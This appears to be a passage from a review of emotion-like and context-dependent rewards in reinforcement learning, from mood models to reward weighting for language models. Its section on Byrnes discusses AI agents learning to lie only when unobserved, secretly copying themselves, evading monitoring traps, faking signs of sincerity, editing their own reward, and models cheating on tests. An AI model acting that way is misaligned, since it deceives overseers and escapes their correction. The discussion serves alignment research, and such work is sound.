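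Neither kind of reading shows that the system feels anything. A few lines of code can calculate joy in the corridor, and the agent would behave the same way if the programmer had named that number x. Broekens defines emotions as experiences with a basis in the body, so his theory assumes that a creature has experiences rather than showing that every system with a temporal difference error does. The maze agent has no body. An agent with homeostatic needs comes closer to his definition, but its hunger is still a number, and a programmer can fully describe its effects without mentioning a feeling.

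Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person with an emotion, and say that these do not imply any subjective experience. In their blackmail test, the "desperate" reading first rose sharply when the model read an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep his affair secret, so at that point the network was representing the executive's desperation rather than the model's own.

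## Mood, habituation and comparison as changes to the reward

Jacobs and colleagues built a maze agent that calculated a value for joy but did not use it. If an agent instead adds an emotion-like variable to its reward, the variable affects what the agent learns, and what the agent learns affects the variable. This feedback loop can speed up learning or prevent it from converging.

### How mood colours the next reward

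In Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, mood is a running average of recent surprises. If the agent expects v, gets r and is in mood m, it makes two updates:

m_new = m + η_m[(r − v) − m]

v_new = v + η_v[(r + km) − v]

The η's are learning rates, and k sets how strongly mood affects perception. The agent learns from the perceived reward r + km, so the same outcome seems better in a good mood than in a bad one.

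Suppose an agent in a neutral mood expects 8, but the outcome has just risen to 10 and stays there. Both learning rates are 0.5.

| Step | Mood, k = 0.5 | Perceived reward | New expectation | Mood, k = 4 | Perceived reward | New expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 10.5 | 9.75 | 1 | 14 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 10.5 | 10.13 | 1 | 14 | 12.75 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 10.31 | 10.22 | −0.25 | 9 | 10.88 |
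| 5 | 0.25 | 10.13 | 10.17 | −1.5 | 4 | 7.44 |

With weak feedback, the expectation slightly overshoots 10 and then settles. With strong feedback, the good mood raises the expectation to 12.75. The real outcome of 10 is then disappointing, so the mood turns bad and the expectation falls to 7.44. At these learning rates, the swings die out if k is below 3 and grow if it is above 3.

An earlier version, by Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, multiplies the outcome by f^m and keeps mood between −1 and 1, so the swings can't grow forever. Mood has no effect on perception if f is 1. In a simulation with a constant outcome of 10 and learning rates of 0.1, the expectation settled at 10 when f was 1, but both expectation and mood kept oscillating when f was 1.2. Lasting oscillations occur when

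f > exp[(1 + η_v/η_m)/r]

which is about 1.2 here. They also need a trigger. An agent that expects exactly 10 from the start stays calm until the outcome changes.

The reward rule stays fixed, with mood as one of its inputs. But the agent keeps a single expectation for all moods, so it has the same problem as the robot that couldn't sense its hunger. The same outcome gives the agent different rewards in different moods, and its expectations can't represent the reason.

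### When a mood is useful

Eldar and colleagues argue that moods help when rewards rise or fall together. Suppose an animal expects 8 pieces of fruit from each of two trees, and good weather has raised both yields to 10. With the weak feedback above, the first tree brings the animal's mood to 1. At the second tree, it perceives 10.5 and raises its expectation to 9.25, compared with 9 without mood. The improvement at the first tree therefore speeds up learning about the second. If only the first tree has improved, however, the animal perceives 8.5 at the second tree and wrongly raises its expectation to 8.25.

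Mood can also help with a single tree if its yield follows a trend. If the yield rises by 1 per visit, an agent with a learning rate of 0.5 and no mood eventually underestimates each yield by 2. With mood at k = 0.5, the gap shrinks to 1.33. Raising the learning rate to 0.75 would shrink the gap equally for a single tree, but it would not change what the agent expects from other trees. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* explains that mood in such models moves towards the rate at which rewards are changing, hence the term "momentum".

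In the model, a low mood could also persist if a person learns faster from good surprises than from bad ones. Suppose outcomes of 1 and −1 are equally likely, and the person's learning rate is 0.2 for good surprises and 0.1 for bad ones. Their expectation settles around 0.33, although the true average is 0, so the average surprise is −0.33. Eldar and colleagues suggest that this kind of unwarranted optimism may contribute to depression.

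### A wheel of fortune

Eldar and Niv tested the loop on 56 people who played slot machines for 25-cent prizes. After the first game, each person won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune, then played two more games with new machines. In a final test without feedback, participants chose between machines from different games, including pairs with the same chance of winning.

Mood rose by 0.38 among winners of the draw and fell by 0.97 among losers, on a scale from −5 to 5. Among people whose questionnaire answers indicated unstable moods, winners then preferred the machines they had played after the draw, and losers preferred those they had played before it. People with stable moods didn't show this bias. The draw did not affect estimates of how often each machine paid out, so it seems to have changed how good a prize felt rather than how frequent prizes seemed.

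Brain scans gave similar evidence. In people with less stable moods, the striatum, an area whose activity tracks prediction errors, responded more strongly to prizes after a win and more weakly after a loss. The full model also fit these people's choices and reported feelings better than versions without mood or without mood's effect on perception. For people with stable moods, including that effect did not improve the fit.

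The evidence for the loop is still limited. The bias in choices appeared in two separate groups, but each result was at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The experiment also included only one large surprise, so it could show a shift in one direction but not a full cycle. Mood cycles in bipolar disorder typically take months, and Eldar and Niv call for long-term studies of patients.

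The first half of the loop, from surprises to mood, has more support. Eldar and colleagues cite a smartphone study of 18,420 people in which happiness depended on whether things were going better than expected, not on total earnings. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* likewise found that prediction errors affected momentary happiness more than the expected values of the gambles did.

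### Getting used to things and wanting more

People also get used to good fortune and compare what they have with what they want. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked whether these habits could help an agent learn. Their agents learned from

w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

where r is the task reward, Q is the agent's current value for the action it took, and ρ is an aspiration level chosen by the designer. The second term represents habituation, since a reward counts for less as the agent comes to expect it. The third represents comparison.

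The agents moved around a seven-by-seven grid with walls, poison and squares that were hard to leave. Food gave a task reward of 1 per step. The table shows the average total task reward of the best agent of each type, found by searching over weights and aspiration levels.

| Environment | Task reward only | Habituation only | Comparison only | Habituation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
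| Each meal sends the agent to a random square | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparison made a large difference in all three environments. Habituation alone helped mainly when the food moved, and adding it to comparison helped there too. In a larger, 13-by-13 grid where food was harder to find, agents with comparison alone scored 103, agents with both scored 130, and agents without comparison did very poorly.

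### Why dissatisfaction helps an agent explore

With comparison, every square without food gives a negative reward. The agent lowers its value for each square it has tried, so untried squares look better. An agent that learns only from the task reward wanders at random until it finds food.

Subtracting a fixed aspiration level ρ from every reward leaves the best policy unchanged in an endless task with discount factor γ. If the agent's value table starts at zero, it makes the same choices as an agent that learns from the plain task reward but starts with every value at ρ/(1 − γ), which is 5 when ρ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99. Comparison is therefore equivalent to optimistic starting values when the aspiration level is fixed and comparison is the only addition. Dubey and colleagues concluded from their simulations that comparison can't be reduced to optimistic starting values, but any difference should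 come from other starting values, habituation or a changing aspiration level.

Habituation subtracts w₂Q from the reward. This has the same effect as dividing the discount factor by 1 + w₂ and multiplying the learning rate by the same factor, except that the rewards are also rescaled. With w₂ = 1, a discount factor of 0.99 becomes 0.495. The agent learns faster but gives less weight to future rewards, which can change the best policy. Dubey and colleagues kept the discount factor fixed and left its interaction with habituation to future work.

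A corridor of four squares shows why this helps when food moves. Suppose the food is in the last square, γ is 0.99 and the aspiration level is 0.95. After a long stay, the value of staying approaches 100 for an agent with only the task reward, 5 with comparison, and 1.04 with both comparison and habituation at full weight. Then the food disappears. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the agent has never tried to leave, so that leaving still has a value of 0, the agent with comparison takes 52 steps without food to value leaving above staying, and the agent with both takes 7. For the agent with only the task reward, the value of staying shrinks by 0.1% per step and never reaches zero, so it leaves only by a random move.

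### What comparison costs

The best aspiration level depends on the environment. It was 0.9 when the agent could stay at the food but 0.05 when it was sent away after each meal. If the level is too low, the agent can settle for squares without food. At −0.1, for instance, an empty square gives a reward of 0.1.

If the aspiration level is too high, the agent may avoid the food. In a simplified version of the large grid, each meal sent the agent back to the start, where repeated visits had made the values very low. After learning a good route, the agent began to put off eating, and took three steps instead of one to reach the food from the square next to it. Habituation reduced this problem because an agent that expects a bad outcome gets a positive reward when the outcome is neutral. Lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through training also helped, raising the score from 132 to 145.

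The aversion can be temporary. When the level was deliberately set too high in the four-square corridor, the agent had learned the right route by step 20, lost it by step 60 and recovered it by step 100.

Dubey and colleagues also treated the agent's combined reward as a simple measure of its happiness. By this measure, the agents that did best at the task were usually somewhat unhappy. In one test, an agent chose 5,000 times among ten options with nearly equal average rewards. Comparison didn't improve its choices. It scored 4,786, while an agent with only the task reward scored 4,792. Its aspiration level was 3.5 but it earned about 0.96 per choice, so it was constantly dissatisfied.

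When the options' average rewards drifted over time, the best strategy was to raise the aspiration level by 0.005 at every step. An agent that did this collected 34,609 points, compared with 32,220 for an agent with only the task reward and 30,880 for one with a fixed aspiration level. Its aspiration level rose from 1.5 to 26.5 over 5,000 steps, so it became less and less satisfied even though it collected the most points.

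These gains depend on the designer extensively tuning the aspiration level, or a schedule for changing it. Other exploration methods may also do better. With ten fixed options that were easier to tell apart, a standard algorithm that favours options it is uncertain about scored 4,876, compared with 4,796 for the best comparison agent. But the standard algorithm did worse than the comparison agents after a sudden change in the rewards, which it was not designed to handle.

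### Pleasure that depends on circumstances

In related robotics research, Cos, Cañamero and colleagues (2013) argue in *Hedonic Value* that a fixed reward may be too simple when the supply of resources changes over time. They gave a simulated agent internal needs and made the reward for a resource depend on the agent's motivational state, as in the homeostatic agents described earlier. When they tested it in environments with different distributions of resources, the way it processed rewards strongly influenced how well its cycles of behaviour adapted and how stable its internal condition remained. This supports matching rewards to circumstances, but it does not show that doing so improves results in every environment.

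Pleasure can also be unrelated to needs, like the bonus for palatable food in Keramati and Gutkin's model. In *Hedonic Quality or Reward?*, Lewis and Canamero (2016) compared this kind of pleasure with pleasure tied to needs, using a robot that had to survive under different conditions.

### When the other options change the value

For people, the value of an outcome also depends on what else was on offer. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, reanalysed an experiment by Bavard and colleagues in which 800 people learned to choose between two symbols at a time. The prize was 10 points in some pairs and 1 point in others. The better symbol in each pair won 75% of the time and the worse one 25%.

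The symbols then appeared in new pairs. One choice was between the worse symbol from a 10-point pair, worth 2.5 points on average, and the better symbol from a 1-point pair, worth 0.75. People chose the more valuable symbol 42% of the time, significantly less than chance.

Bavard and colleagues explained such errors by *range adaptation*, in which people rescale each outcome by the best and worst outcomes available in its context:

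(r − r_min)/(r_max − r_min)

Both prizes then count as 1, so the symbols have learned values of 0.25 and 0.75, and people prefer the wrong one. Clipping the rewards in Ms. Pac-Man had a similar effect.

Molinaro and Collins propose instead that people reward themselves for reaching a goal, in this case choosing the best available option. Their reward is

ωg + (1 − ω)r

where g is 1 if the person reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, and ω is the weight on the goal. The average fitted ω was 0.56. Suppose the points are divided by ten and g is 1 whenever the chosen symbol wins. The symbol from the 10-point pair then has a learned value of 0.25 × (0.56 + 0.44 × 1) = 0.25. The other has 0.75 × (0.56 + 0.44 × 0.1) = 0.45, so this model predicts the same mistake.

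The two accounts differ more clearly with three options. If the options are worth 14, 50 and 86 points, range adaptation puts the middle option's value halfway between the other two. In the goal model, the middle option never earns the goal reward, so its value is closer to the lowest value. With ω = 0.56 and the points rescaled to 0, 0.5 and 1, the goal model's values are 0, 0.22 and 1.

Molinaro and Collins found that the goal model explained behaviour in seven data sets at least as well as range adaptation. They also ran a preregistered experiment with 50 people and two sets of options worth 14, 50 and 86 points. The goal model described the choices better than range adaptation did, and the result held in a replication and a control experiment.

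In a statistical comparison of five models, the goal model was the best fit for 34% of the 800 people in the earlier experiment, more than any other model. Range adaptation was the best fit for 19%, and a simple rule of repeating a choice after a win and switching after a loss was the best fit for another 19%. The remaining participants were split between two other models.

The weight on the goal also varied with the task, averaging 0.60 when people saw the outcomes of both symbols and 0.53 when they saw only the outcome of their own choice. It was also higher when each pair appeared in its own block than when the pairs were mixed. Molinaro and Collins suggest that seeing both outcomes and keeping the pairs separate make it easier to tell which symbol in a pair is better, so people rely more on reaching the goal and less on the points. This would explain why people who had learned the original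 pairs well could do worse when the symbols appeared in new pairs.

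## Rewards that depend on others and on the agent's own thoughts

In the cases so far, the needs and moods that affected an agent's reward were its own. Yoshida and Man, in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, let a partner's hunger affect the reward too. Their agents reliably learned to feed a hungry partner only when the partner's hunger counted as partly their own, not when they could merely see it.

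### One agent with food and one without

The simplest test imitates experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and at each step either eats or passes food to the Partner, which can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy drops to low with probability 0.1 per step unless the agent gets food, and low energy stays low until the agent gets food. The episode ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row.

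The Possessor's reward is the drop in its drive, as in other homeostatic agents. An agent's own drive is 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. Yoshida and Man compared four conditions:

| Condition | Possessor senses the Partner's energy | Partner's drive counts |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes, at half weight |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes, at half weight |

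With affective or full empathy, the Possessor's drive is

D = D_possessor + 0.5 × D_partner

Suppose the Possessor is full and the Partner is hungry. If the Possessor eats, nothing changes and its reward is 0. If it passes the food, it has a 10% chance of becoming hungry, which would raise its own drive by 2.94. Without coupling, passing is worth −0.29 on average, so the Possessor eats, whether or not it can see that the Partner is hungry. With coupling, the Partner's relief adds 0.5 × 2.94 = 1.47 to the Possessor's reward, and passing is worth 1.18 on average. If both agents are hungry, eating earns 2.94 and passing earns 1.47, so the Possessor feeds itself first.

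The experiment had the same outcome. A Possessor with no empathy or only cognitive empathy rarely kept the Partner fed, and episodes stayed short. Both agents survived much longer when the Possessor had affective or full empathy.

A coupled Possessor that can't sense the Partner's energy has to guess when to share. If it considers only its next reward, passing is the better choice once the chance that the Partner is hungry exceeds about 11%. Two steps after a meal that chance is 19%, so about four in five portions passed then would go to a Partner that is still full. Trained agents with affective empathy were similarly wasteful and passed food very often, while those with full empathy passed it more selectively, when the Partner needed it.

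The failure of cognitive empathy depends partly on the reward. A full Possessor that keeps eating earns 0 per step, so it loses nothing when the Partner starves and the episode ends. A bonus for every step survived would have given even a selfish Possessor a reason to share.

### Reading a partner's expression

Yoshida and Man found the same pattern in two larger environments. In a corridor of five squares, the Possessor had to fetch food at one end and carry it to the Partner at the other. In an open field, both agents could move and share food, but an occasional accident left one of them unable to move until the other fed it. Agents without coupling didn't learn to help in either environment.

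In these tests, the simulator supplied the Partner's exact energy level. A further experiment replaced it with an "expression", five numbers that a fixed random network calculated from an agent's energy. Both agents had the same network, so the Possessor could learn to decode its own expressions, using its known energy levels, and then apply the decoder to the Partner's. The table shows how many steps the pair survived in the corridor, averaged over 20 runs.

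| What the Possessor senses | Partner's drive counts | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's expression | No | 356 | 368 |
| Partner's decoded energy | No | 342 | 295 |
| Neither | Yes | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Partner's expression | Yes | 2,625 | 1,125 |
| Partner's decoded energy | Yes | 2,812 | 1,182 |

The averages for coupled agents are uncertain by roughly ±370 to ±800 steps, so the ranking among the three trained versions means little. Surprisingly, coupling helped even with an untrained decoder. Yoshida and Man have no firm explanation. One possibility is that a random decoder's output still changes with the Partner's energy, so an agent that tries to keep the output near zero sometimes has to feed the Partner.

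The agents learned to help, but Yoshida and Man wrote the concern for the Partner's hunger into the drive and chose the weight of 0.5.

### Lying and getting caught lying

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, thinks a reward for good outcomes in the world is not enough. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. Game scores and reward models that score a language model's text fit this definition. Yoshida and Man's coupled reward seems to fit it as well, since it depends on two energy levels and not on what the Possessor is thinking. Curiosity rewards are an exception because they depend on the agent's own predictions.

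His argument has four steps:

1. A penalty for lying applies only when someone detects the lie, so in training it is the same thing as a penalty for getting caught.
2. No detector is perfect, so the agent sometimes lies and profits from it.
3. "Never lie" then predicts the rewards less well than "lie only if nobody will notice", and training favours the better predictor.
4. A capable agent extends the lesson to deceptions it has never tried. It might secretly copy itself onto the internet, since a free copy with money and computers would help with almost any goal.

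Suppose a lie earns 1 point and getting caught loses 10. The chance of getting caught is 95% when someone is checking and 1% otherwise. On average, a lie is worth 1 − 9.5 = −8.5 points when someone is checking and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 when nobody is. An agent that can tell these situations apart earns the most by lying only when nobody is checking. If it can't tell them apart and meets both equally often, each lie loses 3.8 points on average, so it learns to be honest. The problem therefore gets worse as agents get better at detecting when someone is checking. A penalty above 100 points would make lies lose points on average even when nobody is checking, but only until the agent found a situation with a lower risk of getting caught.

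Byrnes admits that the argument is not conclusive, because training often fails to find the policy with the highest reward. Metoyer's agents with a satiation button are an example.

### A spider out of sight

Byrnes's alternative starts from the human brain, in which a thought alone can trigger a reward or a penalty. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he explains that evolution could build a detector that makes seeing a big spider unpleasant, but not one for a hidden spider nearby, because nothing in the person's field of view shows that it is there.

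Suppose seeing a spider gives a reward of −1. A learner might at first assign a value of −0.8 to having a spider behind it, because that resembles seeing one. But it doesn't see the spider, so it gets a reward of 0. If it corrects a tenth of the error each time, the value shrinks to about −0.1 after 20 such occasions. The learner has found that it can avoid the negative reward by not looking at the spider.

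The result is different if the generalization happens before the reward. A predictor that has learned what accompanies visible spiders also responds to the thought of a hidden one and triggers a real penalty of, say, 0.8. The learner's estimate then stays at −0.8 because each such thought triggers the penalty again.

This works only if the predictor stops learning while the spider is out of sight. Otherwise it would learn that hidden spiders are harmless, just as the value estimate did. *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) suggests that the brain similarly pauses learning in a detector for people, which learns what a person is from faces, voices and touch. When nobody is present, the detector keeps responding to thoughts about people but doesn't update. People would then go on caring about an absent friend, even though nothing they see or hear penalizes them for forgetting.

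### Sympathy, approval and pride

Byrnes's *Social drives 1* divides these social rewards into four kinds, according to whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about oneself. The two most relevant here involve friends and people one admires. *Sympathy reward* is pleasure when such people seem happy and displeasure when they seem to suffer. *Approval reward* is pleasure when they seem to think well of oneself and displeasure when they don't. Imagined situations also trigger both rewards. In his account, pride is often the approval reward a person gets from briefly imagining how they look to others.

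If the thought of deceiving a friend carried a penalty of 2 points, the unchecked lie in the example above would be worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, and getting better at avoiding detection would not change that. Byrnes makes the same point by imagining that an all-powerful being offers to get his spouse a bubble tea if he agrees to the destruction of a planet of happy aliens, so far away that nobody will ever know. He would refuse because thinking about the aliens is unpleasant in itself. An agent with a behaviorist reward would get no penalty for accepting.

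He also thinks that pride leads to less scheming than other goals do. Someone who wants to impress a friend tomorrow has a reason to plan, and perhaps to deceive. Pride in being honest depends on what the person is doing now, so it doesn't directly give them a reason to plan.

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) offers a biological hypothesis that divides the brain into a part that learns within a lifetime, including the cortex, and a part with genetically specified drives, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes places the social rewards in a small circuit in the second part, but the neuron groups he proposes are conjectural.

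### Better monitoring as an alternative

A developer could instead try to catch more lies, for example by staging opportunities to misbehave and penalizing the agent when it takes them. Byrnes recommends such traps as a check but doubts that they would change what the agent wants. A prisoner who has been caught escaping several times still wants to leave but gets better at recognizing a bad time to try. The analogy is imperfect because the prisoner wanted freedom before he was punished, whereas an AI would have to learn in training to want to break rules undetected. In Byrnes's view, it learns this from the times when it isn't caught.

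Another objection is that training should favour "follow the rules" over "follow the rules unless nobody will notice", because the first is simpler. Byrnes replies that learning agents handle exceptions easily. An agent playing Pac-Man, for example, can learn that ghosts are dangerous except when they turn blue.

A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that AI overseers don't have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent in training can't systematically exploit them. Byrnes conceded that such overseers might stop the agent from moving far towards scheming, but he still expects it to want to break rules whenever it is sure it won't be caught. The commenter also pointed out that training rewards cover a limited period, so a scheme that takes years to succeed would earn no reward. Byrnes answered that human plans aren't limited in this way, and that his ten-year-old has a 30-year career plan.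 This answer applies to the kind of AI he has in mind, which plans as people do. For other systems, the argument seems to better support the commenter's milder conclusion that scheming might happen.

### How an agent could game a reward for thoughts

People who feel sympathy for a suffering friend can feel better by helping or by no longer noticing. *Social drives 1* lists several ways to stop noticing, such as looking away, seeing the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant or as less than a person, and deciding that the sufferer is fine. Byrnes thinks people do all of these things, and that approval reward is part of why they don't always resort to them, since they like to think of themselves as compassionate.

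Sympathy can also lead to harm when it works as intended. By itself, it would favour slipping a mood-lifting drug into an unhappy person's drink against their wishes. Some people might also feel it for things that can't suffer, such as teddy bears.

A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that an AI agent could also learn to fake whatever internal sign of sincerity the reward measured, so that "unless you can get away with it" would apply to its thoughts as well. Byrnes partly agreed. He had never claimed that every reward of this kind is safe, and he thinks curiosity makes an AI harder to align. Another commenter proposed reducing the reward in proportion to its uncertainty, an approach related to the risk-averse agents described earlier.

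### The reward is not the motive

Even a well-designed reward function does not determine what the agent will want. An agent plans using the values it has learned, which can differ from the reward. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the example of an addictive drug. Taking it would produce a large reward in the brain, yet many people avoid it because they don't want to become addicted. An alcoholic who wants to quit may even take disulfiram, which changes the reward for drinking by making it unpleasant.

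This is good for the person, but a designer who relied on the reward function to predict behaviour would be wrong. An AI could similarly judge a plan by its learned values and edit its own reward function before any penalty could correct those values.

The gap between the reward and the agent's motives can also help. If training continues long enough, the motives fit the reward closely, including its mistakes, such as leaving undetected lies unpunished. If learning pauses earlier, the agent may keep a simpler motive such as honesty, but the designer then has less control over how that motive extends to new situations. Byrnes has no solution to this trade-off.

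Several motives can also fit the same rewards. An agent may write good papers because it wants good papers, because it wants to impress the graders or because it wants the reward itself. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, warns that focusing on the desire for reward overlooks similar motives that are at least as plausible. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when training selects for reasoning about reward. In the model, a wider variety of training tasks makes such reasoning more likely to become dominant, even if it was rare at the start. For real systems, this result is a hypothesis that experiments could test.

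### How far the argument reaches language models

A commenter on Byrnes's post *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) thought that the rewards for language models are already complex. Developers write principles, and a second language model uses them to judge answers. Such a reward is still behaviorist by Byrnes's definition, because the judge scores only the text the first model produces, however detailed the principles are.

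But he does not think that current language models scheme as a result. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he claims that their abilities come almost entirely from imitating human text, and that people are mostly not ruthless. His argument would apply to them if reinforcement learning became the main source of their abilities. In 2025, he noted that models trained with rewards for verifiably correct answers often lied and cheated, and he expected that further training of this kind would dilute what they had learned from people.

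Byrnes thinks imitation can't carry an AI far beyond human knowledge. He thinks a system that got there, whether a modified language model or something new, would have to choose actions for their consequences, and he expects such systems to be ruthless by default. Commenters disputed both claims. One noted that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language model training, so Byrnes should be less sure that imitation explains what the models can do. The commenter also suggested that a model built on human imitation might keep human-like goals as it learned to pursue them more effectively.

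### What would count as evidence

As of October 2026, the proposal has not led to code or an experiment. In a later post, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines a developer asking him what reward function to write for a human-like AI, and treats this as a question he is still working on. He also corrects a mistake in his earlier thinking about ruthlessness. He says his biological hypotheses need experimental data, especially maps of the brain's wiring.

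The closest experiment, by Yoshida and Man, supports the modest claim that agents can know about a partner's need without being motivated to meet it. It doesn't test whether agents stay concerned about a partner they can't see, or whether rewarding an agent's thoughts prevents deception.

A commenter on Byrnes's 2025 post outlined a small test of the second question. An agent would learn a task where it sometimes saw information it was not supposed to use, such as a programming agent seeing the tests for its code. Researchers could penalize internal activity that initially accompanies cheating and measure whether the agent stops cheating or learns to cheat without that activity. Sofroniew and colleagues measured some internal activity of this kind using emotion vectors in Claude, but they did not train the model on those readings.

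An experiment in Yoshida and Man's corridor could address the first question. The Possessor would get an extra action that hid the Partner from view. If its drive depended only on the expression it could see, it might learn to hide the Partner instead of feeding it. A second Possessor would have a predictor that kept responding to a hidden Partner and learned only while the Partner was visible. If that agent still carried food to a Partner it couldn't see, the spider argument would have its first experimental support.

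## Language models trained with weights that change by context

To train a language model by reinforcement learning, developers give it prompts, score its answers and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A program can check whether a maths answer is correct or whether the output has the right format. Helpfulness and safety are harder to check, so developers usually score them with reward models trained on human judgments. The reward is a weighted sum of the scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests starting with weights of 2 for safety, 1 for helpfulness and 0.5 for format, because a harmful answer is much worse than a mediocre one.

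One set of reward weights can't suit every prompt. Suppose a nurse asks about the signs of an overdose, and a full answer scores 0.4 higher on helpfulness and 0.3 lower on safety than a refusal. Someone else asks for an untraceable poison, and a full answer scores 0.9 higher on helpfulness and 0.6 lower on safety. If helpfulness has a weight of 1, the reward favours answering the nurse only if the safety weight is below 1.33, and favours refusing the poison request only if it is above 1.5. No single weight does both. With a safety weight of 2, for example, the reward favours refusing both requests. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the same pattern in practice, where aggressive safety training makes models refuse harmless requests and training for usefulness can erode safety.

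### Weights chosen from the prompt

An early solution was to switch between scores. Meta trained Llama 2, released in 2023, using the safety score as the reward if it had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe answer, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score. An answer to an untagged prompt with a helpfulness score of 0.9 therefore received a reward of 0.9 if its safety score was 0.2, but only 0.1 if its safety score was 0.1. For untagged prompts, raising the safety score further above 0.15 did not increase the reward. This is a state-dependent reward, with the prompt as part of the state.

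ArmoRM, a reward model that Haoxiang Wang and colleagues released in 2024, uses gradual weighting instead of a switch. It scores an answer on 19 qualities, and a small network reads the prompt and gives each quality a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Choosing weights this way doesn't make the scores reliable. In *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ArmoRM picked the better of two answers 88% of the time on the RewardBench benchmark but only 56% of the time on JudgeBench, which has harder pairs.

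*Pragma-VL* (2026) applies the idea to models that read images as well as text. Its reward model outputs separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, along with a total that weighs them according to the query. It learns the separate scores and the total together. The language model trains on the total, and developers can inspect the separate scores. Other methods adapt the weights to the user, according to *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025).

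Developers can also keep the weights fixed and vary the prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in every run, but paired each reward model with its own prompts. The safety model scored answers to prompts designed to provoke violations. Some tension between safety and user satisfaction remained.

### Rubrics written for a single prompt

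A rubric changes the criteria as well as their weights. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model read a reference answer to each medical or scientific question and wrote 7 to 20 criteria for judging other answers. It labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the general formula for such a reward:

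r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

Here s₁ is the answer's score on the first criterion, w₁ is that criterion's weight for this prompt, and K is the number of criteria.

Suppose a parent asks how to treat a child's fever. The rubric gives 5 points for the correct dose, 3 for asking the child's weight and 2 for saying when to see a doctor. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, divides such points by their total, so the weights here would be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An answer that meets the first and third criteria earns 0.7. If it also contains a pitfall, such as recommending aspirin, it loses all of this credit and any credit for a correct final answer. This veto prevents an answer from making up for a dangerous mistake by satisfying many minor criteria.

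When a rubric is used as a reward, someone has to decide how many points each criterion deserves. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats the criteria like exam questions. A network reads the prompt and each criterion, then predicts the criterion's difficulty and how well it separates good answers from bad ones. The reward is the answer's estimated quality, given which criteria it met. In the standard model of this type, the estimate depends on the sum of the met criteria's separating powers, which take the place of points. With Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, the method scored 1.7 points higher across four test sets than GRPO, a common training algorithm. The gain on hard medical and scientific criteria was 2.8 to 5.6 points.

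Models may still learn the easy criteria first. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on rubrics with about seven criteria per prompt. The model improved most in style, phrasing and format, but continued to miss some criteria about content and facts.

### A penalty that the prompt sets

A prompt can also state the penalty for a mistake. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models make up facts partly because most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can't lose points. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed used this kind of grading.

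They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the prompt. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model is right with probability q, answering earns on average

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when q is above t. A model that is 80% sure should therefore answer in the first three cases below and abstain in the last:

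| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering when 80% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

(Kalai and colleagues list the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above 67%.)

Without a stated threshold, a model must use the same level of caution in every situation, like the robot that couldn't sense its hunger. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured this level in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. With no threshold in the prompt, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its estimated chance of being correct was about 77%. That threshold would be the right one for a penalty of about 3.3.

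Kalai and colleagues proposed the penalty for scoring tests, but other researchers soon used it for training. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on maths problems with this reward and random thresholds. The model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and too often even at t = 0, where abstaining has no benefit. They concluded that random thresholds made the training signal too noisy.

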